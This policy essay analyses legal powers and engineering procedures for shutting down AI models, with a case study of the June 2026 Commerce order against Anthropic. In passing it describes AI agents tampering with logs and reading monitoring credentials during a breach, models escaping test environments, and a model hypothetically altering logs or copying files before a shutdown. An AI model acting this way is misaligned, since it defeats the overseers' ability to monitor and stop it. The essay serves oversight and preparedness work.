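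The division between legal and technical gaps is less reliable. Perez's rules classified harms from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Someone who thinks the main problem is that platforms can't reliably detect such content would call many of these gaps technical. The two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez has no figure for how often they agreed on legal versus technical gaps. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

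The overall result is also a poor guide to critical harm. Only 13 of the 506 legal gaps involved physical harm, compared with 51 technical gaps. For systems that pursued a goal over many steps with little supervision, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones by 30 to 5. Those 30 cases included 15 vehicles and eight robots but only six software agents, and the data end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. The study therefore supports creating legal authority in general, but its limited evidence suggests that, for the systems these bills cover, the ability to stop them is missing more often than the legal authority to do so.

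Organisations made the decision in most of the 241 cases where a system was stopped. Companies accounted for 76 of the stops, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers for 34. Built-in technical stops accounted for the other 32. In one of the agency cases, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes. The proposed shutdown powers would let officials do something similar to an AI model.

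### Public powers in the United States

No AI-specific law in the United States currently gives officials the power to order a shutdown. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports of critical safety incidents but do not let anyone interrupt the model. Perez identifies California's AI Transparency Act as the closest equivalent. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the provider can keep running the same system for everyone else.

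The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary could then order action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy, up to a complete shutdown.

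Suppose the department issues an order at noon on Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, but asking does not pause the order. If it asks at the deadline, the department has until the following Monday to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The bill does not expressly require the company to seek reconsideration first, and it does not prevent the court from suspending the order during its review, as appeals courts ordinarily can.

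The words "has occurred" limit the department's ability to prevent harm. If intelligence showed that a group planned to use a model to attack a water plant the next day, the department could not issue an order, because no covered incident would have occurred yet. The bill mentions "credible risk", but only when describing the measures a company might have to be able to take. Its behavioural triggers partly make up for this limit by letting the department act once a model has hidden something from a monitor, even if nobody has been hurt.

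The department also has to learn about the incident in time. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for a power meant to be used in emergencies. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The attack was already over by then, so even an immediate federal order could not have prevented it.

The bill doesn't set an end date for an order or conditions for restarting the model. If the company fixes the problem on day 70, its deadlines for reconsideration and court review will both have passed. The company could argue that the order is no longer proportionate, but the bill provides no procedure for making that argument. A better rule would have each order lapse after seven days unless the department renews it with current evidence.

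Disobeying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company earning more than that from the model might find it cheaper to pay the penalty. But the department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order, and a company that defied the court would risk contempt.

Under the proposal in California's November report, officials could order a shutdown before any harm occurs. According to UA.News, they would need strong evidence that a model was about to cause a catastrophe or that people were at serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. After every order, the state's emergency office would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

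According to Al Bayan, the state could intervene only in exceptional cases where the developer cannot or will not contain a grave danger, and a full shutdown would be the last resort. The federal bill does not require the government to let the company act first, so Homeland Security could issue an order to a company that was already dealing with the problem.

Letting the company act first makes sense because its engineers know the system best. But a company could delay an order for hours by saying it was working on a solution. A bill should set a deadline, perhaps an hour after officials notify the company, after which the state can treat the company as having failed. The deadline should be shorter if people are in immediate danger. The bill should also name the official who decides and a deputy, for the same reason that a developer's own plan should.

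California would have better information than Homeland Security. Under the report's proposal, companies would have to notify the state of most serious incidents within 48 hours and of imminent catastrophic risks within 24. Independent evaluators would also give the state their unredacted findings. But 24 hours is too long if officials may need to stop a model within one hour, so companies should have to call officials immediately about any imminent danger.

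California is unlikely to have this power soon. Wiblin says a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The Legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. In a special session, a simple majority would be enough, but the law would take effect about three months after the session ended.

### Public powers in Europe and Asia

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission a related power. The Commission can order a company that offers a general-purpose model to limit its supply, take it off the market or recall it. The article applies from August 2, 2026, according to Goryachev. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

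Article 93 governs whether a model is on the market and gives no direct power to stop inference. A developer could withdraw a model from the EU and still run it for customers elsewhere and for its own staff. The Act requires some AI products to have a stop function, but Perez points out that no public authority has the power to use it. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models commits signatories to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each signatory decides for itself whether they are.

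The Commission may also not hear about an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a store of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office. The article attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report.

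South Korea and Vietnam have powers closer to an emergency stop. Perez doubts that South Korea's power would work in a real emergency, because any central government agency can use it and no institution is specifically responsible for it. He considers Vietnam's law more complete than any other national law in assigning responsibility for stopping a system. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

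| Power | Status | What officials must find | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | A covered incident has occurred | Proportionate action, including a shutdown |
| California's November report | Recommendation | Strong evidence that a catastrophe is imminent or that people may lose control of the model; company cannot or will not act | The least restrictive effective measure, including a shutdown |
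| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Emergency shutdown, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force | A serious incident, and that action is necessary | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment |

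### Misuse of the power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that officials would abuse a shutdown power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandated kill switch for communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The article compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

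A recent dispute makes this worry more credible. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* (Batt, 2026) reports that the Secretary of Defense then designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, alleging that the government had retaliated against it for its speech and denied it due process. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the government's action was likely unlawful retaliation.

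The bill's sponsors would reply that the government already uses other laws to restrict models, so a dedicated statute would make its actions more predictable. When Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill, he cited recent White House restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and called for "clear authority and process", according to an article on his office's website. One of those restrictions was the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the order exposed enormous federal power without a coherent standard for using it, according to a summary in the Small Wars Journal.

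This reply would be stronger if the bill had a narrower trigger. Almost any unintended goal counts as a loss of control, so an official looking for an excuse could probably find one at any large developer. The Secretary must consult two other officials, but they can't block the order, and all three serve the President. The bill also leaves the other powers in place, so a government that disliked the bill's conditions could go back to export controls.

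Lisa Klaassen and Frazier also consider it unclear who would order a shutdown and when the order would be justified. The federal bill names the official but is too open about when an order is justified. Congress could use a narrower definition for shutdown orders than for reports, require the department to publish its reasons within a few days, and make the new procedure the only way to shut down a model for safety reasons.

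### Due process

The due-process objection is that a company could lose a model earning millions of dollars a day before anyone outside the government had heard its side. American courts allow the government to act before a hearing in real emergencies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors immediately close dangerous surface mines, because the operators could get a prompt review afterward.

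The Kill Switch Act's procedure resembles that law in its speed, but the first review is weak. The same department that issued the order reconsiders it, and can refuse by not answering, which leaves the company and the court with no reasons to examine. The appeals court is independent, but the bill sets no deadline for its decision. Congress could require the department to give written reasons with the order and the court to rule within days on whether to suspend it.

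A company could also argue that it has a right to a jury before being fined. The bill gives the company notice and a chance for a hearing before the department imposes a fine, but in 2024 the Supreme Court held that people facing fines for securities fraud from another federal agency had a right to a jury.

California's plan would face similar questions. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the shutdown power on due-process grounds. They might also argue that the law violates free speech or regulates activity outside the state.

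### Free speech and interstate commerce

A shutdown stops people from using a model to write, read and publish, so companies and users could argue that it violates the First Amendment. Their case would be strongest if officials ordered the shutdown because they disliked the model's answers. If the model had been breaking into computers, the government could argue that the order targeted conduct rather than speech. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing a bookstore over prostitution on the premises, since the closure had nothing to do with the books.

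The argument is less convincing when the danger comes from information, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. The government would be acting because of what the model writes, and a full shutdown would also block millions of harmless conversations. An order to stop the model from discussing the dangerous subject, or to suspend the responsible accounts, would be easier to defend. California's requirement to use the least restrictive effective measure would therefore help the state defend its orders in court, as well as helping its residents.

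The interstate-commerce objection applies only to state laws, which courts sometimes strike down if they discriminate against businesses from other states or burden trade too heavily. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the affected farms were in other states. That decision helps California, but the ban covered only sales inside the state, while a shutdown order could turn off a model running in Texas for a customer in Florida.

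California would have a stronger case if the company operated the model from the state or if the danger threatened people there. It could also limit an order to Californian users, but that would do little to stop an agent attacking a Californian power company from a server in Ohio. Federal policy makes a lawsuit more likely. According to CSIS, the Trump administration's strategy is to dismantle regulation it considers burdensome, and its main policy documents include a December 2025 executive order on a national AI framework.

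### A false sense of safety

Thierer also thinks a legal requirement could give companies "a sort of false baseline of safety", and they would stop improving once they met it. He doubts the government could use the bill quickly against a real intrusion, and says it could put American developers at a disadvantage because Chinese ones would not have to comply. *Reason* calls the bill a possible overreaction to a single incident.

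The last point has weakened since July. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026), which prints the Governor's announcement of the California report, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. The harm to competition also looks modest compared with that of a system requiring approval before release, because developers could release models without waiting for the government. Still, an unjustified shutdown could send customers to a foreign competitor.

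Supporters answer the point about a false baseline by arguing that no baseline exists now. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), says that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. Perez's review of company policies supports this argument. It found that companies' main safety policies leave out a shutdown commitment, so companies are unlikely to be competing on one.

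But Thierer is right that companies could comply on paper. The federal bill does not require written conditions for a shutdown, so a developer might build a switch that stops inference without writing down when to use it. The switch would then be of no use until the department noticed the emergency itself and issued an order. Congress could reduce that risk by adding SB 1047's requirement for written conditions and specifying that each must include a threshold, a named decision-maker, a time limit and a default.

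## Carrying out a shutdown without causing new harm

Once the person in charge has decided to stop a model, engineers need to work in an order that prevents automatic restarts, saves the evidence and limits the damage to customers who rely on the service. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act prescribes such an order. A developer that runs its own service and also sells through cloud partners could use this one:

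1. Confirm authority: check that the order comes from someone entitled to give it.
2. Freeze changes: turn off automatic restarts, software releases and the routine deletion of logs.
3. Block new sessions: close the developer's gateways and have the cloud partners close theirs.
4. Stop agents' credentials: revoke the keys agents use to reach other systems, and cancel their scheduled jobs.
5. Stop the replicas.
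6. Notify users.
7. Preserve the weights and records: lock the weights and copy the logs to storage that staff can't alter.
8. Confirm completion: look for replicas that are still running, and report to whoever gave the order.
9. Investigate, then decide whether to restart.

Staff first check that the order comes from someone with the authority to give it, because a fake order would be an easy way to take a service down. They can call back on a number agreed in advance, which should take a few minutes at most. Meanwhile, the incident lead can suspend suspicious accounts, since a mistaken suspension is easy to reverse.

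If engineers stop replicas before freezing changes, the management software may replace them, or a colleague may release a new version during the shutdown. The freeze also keeps evidence from being deleted. Anthropic keeps customer data from its model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. If a company deletes such data after 30 days and discovers an attack three weeks after it began, it has nine days before the first records are deleted.

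Blocking new sessions before revoking credentials keeps users from starting new agents with fresh keys. Credentials should be revoked before replicas are stopped because an agent's scripts can keep running without the model, and many fail once their keys stop working. But an agent that loses access while moving patient records between databases may leave both copies incomplete, so agents doing such work should save their progress at points where it is safe to stop.

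Preservation comes late in the list because copying takes time, but a replica's working memory disappears when the replica ends. Staff should save the memory of a few suspicious replicas first if doing so takes only seconds. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does not rank its duties to preserve the weights and records, notify users and confirm compliance. Staff can tell most customers about the shutdown after the gateways close, since an earlier warning might alert an attacker, but a hospital may need to know beforehand.

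### What happens during a delay

Suppose a service handles 50,000 requests a second and takes five minutes to stop. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If it runs at full speed until the end, it answers

50,000 × 300 = 15 million

more requests after the decision. If the replicas stop at an even pace over the five minutes, the number is about 7.5 million. If the developer closes every gateway within 20 seconds, only 1 million new requests get in, however long the replicas take to stop.

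Deciding to shut down the model may take longer than shutting it down. If 20 minutes pass between the alert and the decision, the model answers 60 million requests in that time. Halving the delay would prevent 30 million of them, twice as many as making the five-minute shutdown instantaneous.

The number of requests is a poor guide to the harm, though. If one request in a million is dangerous, the 15 million include about 15 dangerous ones. But 200 agents attacking outside computers, each sending a command every ten seconds, would send 6,000 commands in five minutes. If staff revoke the agents' credentials after 30 seconds, only the first 600 commands could work.

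### Stopping at once or gradually

In a gradual stop, the operator refuses new work and lets existing work finish. If an average answer takes 20 seconds, the service in the example has 50,000 × 20, or 1 million, answers in progress when the gateways close. Most would finish within a minute or two. Some agents work for many hours, so the operator also needs a cut-off time.

Suppose stopping a model abruptly would cost customers $4 million, and winding the service down evenly over 30 minutes would avoid that cost. If the danger falls in proportion to the service, the gradual stop exposes people to the equivalent of 15 minutes at full danger. The gradual stop is better only if the model's expected harm at full service is below about $267,000 a minute ($4 million divided by 15).

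An immediate stop is also safer when the model might react. A model that can read its operators' messages could learn of the shutdown and use the extra half hour to alter logs or copy files. A gradual stop makes more sense when testers have found a dangerous ability that nobody seems to be using yet. The operator can often combine the two by stopping agents and suspicious accounts immediately and giving other customers 30 minutes. This combination would be a mistake if the model had gained control of the management software, because every replica would then be suspect.

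### The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu later said that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems", although Anthropic itself turned them off for everyone.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, both using the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

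Amazon took its findings to the government on the evening of June 11. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The models stayed up. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

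The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited that risk in his letter and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

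The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation and needed no review by other departments (S&P Global (2026)).

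Copies of the public notices show how the shutdown spread that evening (IsDown, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026; IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026; Pingoru, *Notion incident*, 2026).

| Eastern time, June 12 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | The government calls Anthropic |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written order arrives |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
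| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion, which makes workplace software, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 in its product |

Users lost access more than four and a half hours after the written order. Anthropic was talking to officials for part of that time, so the delay doesn't measure how fast its engineers could work. The shutdown also required action from other companies. Amazon had to revoke access on its own platform, and Notion had to change its own product.

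A developer can carry out a narrow order only if it already has the information the order depends on, in this case each user's nationality. In its two statements, Anthropic described ending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not mention stopping replicas or training. Its other models stayed available.

Service returned in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions and to its own foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On June 30, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 and said the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This was reasonable because its users were known organisations, many of them defending critical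 infrastructure, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

The conditions for restarting were less clear. On the day of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which Anthropic could not do for it (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). On June 18, four members of Congress, including Lieu, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

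Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to tell how much the new filter contributed to the decision to lift the export restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear what had persuaded officials.

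Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so. The AI Kill Switch Act has no restart criteria either. A workable rule would require the developer to identify the cause of the failure, test the fix against that failure and variations on it, and return the model to a limited group first. The developer should also decide in advance what would trigger another shutdown.

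### Customers who depend on the model

Security teams that were using Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it in the June shutdown. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Attackers could still use other models during the shutdown.

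Both models had been out for only three days, so few organisations could have built essential services on them. A model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would be much harder to withdraw. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions, and each day the model catches four dangerous errors that the pharmacists would miss. If the hospital has no replacement, an 18-day shutdown would let 72 errors through. (These figures are also invented.) A bank that uses the model to screen payments for fraud would have to delay the payments or let more fraud through, and a software company's coding agents might stop halfway through an update.

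Developers would have found it hard to carry out SB 1047's duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, because they may not know who depends on their models. A hospital that uses a model, for example, probably bought its software from another company, which may reach the model through a cloud platform. The developer would then see only a large account with many requests.

A developer could address this by asking business customers in advance whether anyone's safety, including that of their own customers, depends on the model. Those that say yes would name a contact who answers at night and show that they can work without the model for a set time. Spencer Fane suggests that customers ask their AI vendors for similar assurances, including proof that the vendor can substitute another model.

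The federal bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rule on shutdown capabilities, but the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement. An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which covers the danger from the model but not the danger from shutting it down. Congress could require the Secretary to consider both, except when doing so would delay an order needed to save lives.

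### When the fallback has the same fault

One of the federal bill's graduated measures is moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This could keep the hospital's prescription checks running, but only if the replacement is safe and has enough capacity.

In June the obvious replacement was Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Notion switched customers' agents to it, and Amazon told its cloud users that they could keep using it. Yet Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and produce the same demonstration exploit. Either these abilities were dangerous enough to justify the order, and customers had moved to a model that shared them, or they were routine, as Anthropic argued, and the report was weak grounds for a shutdown.

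The government could answer that it was worried about what else the bypass might unlock, and that Opus 4.8 was a safer fallback because Fable 5's underlying model was far better at hacking. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of those stronger abilities.

Whether a fallback is safe depends on where the fault lies:

| Fault | Earlier version from the same developer | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|
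| Dangerous ability acquired in the latest training | May lack it | May have it |
| Hole in the developer's filters | Shares it if it uses the same filters | Has different filters, with their own weaknesses |
| Developer's management software is compromised | Shares the problem | Does not share it, unless both run on the same compromised system |
| Agent's instructions or tools are faulty | Shares the problem if the customer reuses them | Same |

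The developer should run its dangerous-capability tests on the fallback before an emergency. When a shutdown begins, it can also replay the inputs that caused the failure and see whether the fallback fails the same way. If it does, or if nobody can tell, customers need a procedure that doesn't use AI, such as having a second pharmacist check prescriptions.

Capacity is easier to plan for. Suppose the original service handled 50,000 requests a second, 3,000 of them from customers whose work affects people's safety, and the fallback can handle 20,000. If the gateway serves those 3,000 first, it can answer 17,000 of the other 47,000, or about 36%. Without a priority list, the hospital would compete with everyone else for capacity. Engineers can add capacity by loading the older model onto chips that the stopped replicas were using, so the freeze on changes needs to allow this.

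Opus 4.8 had elevated errors 73 minutes after Anthropic announced the June suspension, according to IsDown. It also had errors earlier that week, so extra demand from the suspension may not have been the cause.

### Who has to be ready

A developer can carry out this sequence only if cloud companies, customers and officials already know their parts in it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines such preparations. It considers cases in which people fail to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results.

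They found that governments and companies had no common framework for recognising or responding to these cases, and didn't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs mattered most. Companies' safety policies differed on when to pass a problem to someone with more authority, and there were no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking.

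The RAND report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. It recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. For governments, it recommends considering mandatory incident reporting and setting up protected channels for employees to raise concerns. It also calls for developers, government AI institutes and the relevant departments to coordinate across industries and borders.

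SB 53 has since done some of this by requiring reports of certain incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The missing threshold still caused trouble in June 2026. That case involved bypassing safeguards rather than a loss of control, but officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the same Amazon report was and had no agreed scale for judging it.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating bypasses of a model's safeguards. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also plans to monitor the main channels for reports of bypasses around the clock. The scale could help officials decide how quickly to act on a bypass, but it would not help much with an agent that escapes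 without anyone attacking its safeguards.

Coordination needs planning because one company can have several roles in a shutdown. In the June case, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found the bypass, reported it to the government, and then had to remove the models from its own cloud platform. An emergency contact list should name a person for each role, since the researcher who reports a flaw is unlikely to be the engineer who can revoke access.

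Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. The nine steps depend on staff still controlling the gateways and management software. If staff have lost that control, they may have to start by asking the data centre's operator to disconnect the machines from the network. The developer therefore needs to arrange in advance who can make that request and how the operator will verify it.

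## Showing that the shutdown works

In the last step of the shutdown sequence, staff look for replicas that are still running, and they can miss some even when acting in good faith. If OpenAI had been answering a government order in July 2026, it could have confirmed that its research model was off, six days before it found another version still running.

An inspector who has to judge such a confirmation should ask for four things:

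- an inventory of every replica, and of every credential the model's agents could use
- the record of a timed drill
- evidence from systems that the model cannot alter
- a list of everything that stayed on, with the reason and the name of someone who can stop it.

The last list would include the stored weights, licensed copies on customers' own hardware and any scripts that agents left on other people's machines. An empty list from the developer of a popular model would probably mean that the search was incomplete.

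### Reconciling the inventory

Inspectors often check a random sample because checking everything takes too long. That works badly here. Suppose a developer has 10,000 replicas and 10 of them keep running after a shutdown. An inspector picks 300 at random and checks whether they are off. Each leftover replica has a 97% chance of not being among the 300, so the chance of missing all ten is about

(1 − 300/10,000)^10 = 0.97^10 ≈ 0.74.

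The inspector would pass this failed shutdown about 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, the inspector would need to check about 2,600 replicas. If only one replica were still running, the inspector would need to check 9,500 for the same chance of finding it.

An inspector needs to check every replica, because a single one left running with the right access can do serious damage. Sampling works for a financial auditor only because a few wrong invoices barely change the total. Checking every replica is practical, since a script can query 10,000 of them in minutes.

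Replicas missing from the inventory are harder to detect because sampling the inventory can't reveal them. To find them, the developer has to compare the inventory with records kept in other systems for other purposes, such as chip assignments for each job, logs of which machines loaded the weights, and bills from cloud partners.

If each replica uses 16 chips, 10,000 replicas should use 160,000. Suppose the assignment records show 160,480 chips, enough for 30 more replicas. Staff trace 18 of those to a research team and eight to safety testers, but can't explain the other four. The developer should not report a complete shutdown until it has identified those four and stopped every copy that the order covers.

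Comparing two separate searches also gives a rough estimate of how many replicas both missed. For example, suppose a search of chip records finds 40 unlisted replicas, a search of network records finds 50, and 32 appear in both. The network search found 32 of the chip search's 40, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all unlisted replicas, there are about 62 in total. The two searches together found 58, so about four are probably still missing. The true number could be higher, because whatever hid a replica from one search may also have hidden it from the other.

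Credentials need the same full check. A script that tries 50,000 revoked keys at 100 a second finishes in just over eight minutes. The developer should also test open sessions, since a session that an agent started with a key may stay open after the key is revoked. The developer should get its list of credentials from the systems that issue them, because an agent may have created some that no employee knows about.

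### Evidence the model cannot alter

The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs and read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. After such an incident, a log entry for each stopped replica is weak evidence if the model's agents could have written it. Better evidence comes from network switches, power meters, the small management computers built into servers, and the cloud partners' own records. The developer should keep these sources under accounts that no model can use, and copy the readings to storage that nobody can overwrite.

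Each kind of evidence has blind spots, and power readings can miss a few replicas running among many idle chips. If a chip draws 700 watts when working and 100 when idle, ten working replicas on 160 chips draw 96 kilowatts more than they would at rest. That is only 0.6% of the 16 megawatts drawn by 160,000 idle chips, and a change in the weather could hide it if the meter also measures cooling. On a rack of 64 idle chips, one working replica would raise the draw from 6.4 to 16 kilowatts, which is easy to detect. The inspector should therefore ask for readings from each rack, and for the chips to stay idle for a few minutes before they take on other work. Even these readings show only that nobody is running inference, because chips with a replica loaded and waiting draw little more power than empty ones.

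The inspector can also send test requests through every route to the model: the app, the API, each cloud partner, the staff's tools, the fine-tuned versions and the queue for delayed jobs. Some of these requests should come from accounts the developer can't recognise as the inspector's. If any request gets an answer, the inspector has to find out which model produced it, because the router may have switched to a fallback model.

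### Paper exercises, partial drills and live stops

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, advice for companies' risk officers, recommends writing down how to disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what breaks as a result. It recommends that companies then have staff talk through an emergency in a tabletop exercise, run a live drill where feasible, and keep the results, including the failures, as evidence.

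The table compares three kinds of exercise for the service with 10,000 replicas. The costs are illustrative and assume 15 staff at $150 an hour, chips at $2 an hour, and the $5 million an hour that a full stop cost in the earlier false-alarm example.

| Exercise | What happens | Cost | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper exercise | Staff talk through a shutdown for half a day | $9,000 | Whether people know their roles, and whether the contact list is right | Every technical control |
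| Partial drill | Engineers stop 500 replicas for an hour and check the results over a full day | $34,000 | Real timings, and whether replicas restart | The whole service at once; any partner who did not take part |
| Live stop | Engineers stop everything for an hour | About $5 million | Whether the full sequence works, including partners and fallbacks | A model that has taken over the controls |

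A paper exercise is worth doing first because it finds simple mistakes, such as a listed deputy who has left the company, but it doesn't show that the software works. A partial drill yields much more for the effort, although its results don't reliably predict how a full shutdown would go. Management software that ends 500 replicas in two minutes may stall when it has to end 10,000.

Testing a shutdown on a live model is expensive mainly because customers depend on the model, so the best time to do it is before release. Developers also retire old models regularly, and they could shut down the last replicas using the emergency procedure instead of the usual one. This would test whether the procedure works for partners and credentials as well as replicas, at almost no extra cost.

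The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the closest there has been to a public, live shutdown of a leading model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) counts it as a nineteen-day shutdown. It is good evidence that Anthropic and its partners can end access quickly, but it provides no evidence that they can stop every replica.

One successful drill is also weak evidence of reliability. As with repeated tests of a model, the developer would need 29 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that its plan fails less than 10% of the time. At one drill a quarter, that takes more than seven years, and by then the developer will have replaced most of the system. Weekly partial drills on different parts of the service would reach 29 in about seven months, but the result would apply only to the parts they cover.

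### Deciding whether a drill passed

The developer and the inspector should agree on the passing mark before the drill, for the same reason that testers set a threshold before they measure a dangerous ability. For the service in the example, and with the illustrative time limits suggested earlier for a statute, a drill could pass if:

- every gateway, including the partners', refuses new requests within 15 minutes
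- the last replica on the developer's own machines ends within an hour, and the last one run by a partner or customer within a day
- every revoked credential fails when staff try it
- the inventory matches the chip records, with no unexplained replicas
- nothing restarts without a recorded decision
- the inspector finds nothing running that is missing from the list of what stayed on.

Shutdown time should be measured from when the order arrives. In June, users lost access to Fable 5 more than four and a half hours after the written order, but only about 70 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension. A developer that could choose the starting point would prefer the one that gives the shorter time.

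A shutdown test should measure the time until the last copy stops, because an average can look short even when some copies fail to stop promptly, and those failures are the ones that matter. If 9,990 replicas stop in four minutes and ten run for six hours, the average is still under four and a half minutes.

The inspector should also choose the time of the drill. A drill that staff expect on a Tuesday morning, with the best engineers at their desks, tests only the best case. An unannounced drill has its own risks, so a few senior people should know that it is a drill and be able to call it off, and any customer whose work affects people's safety needs a warning.

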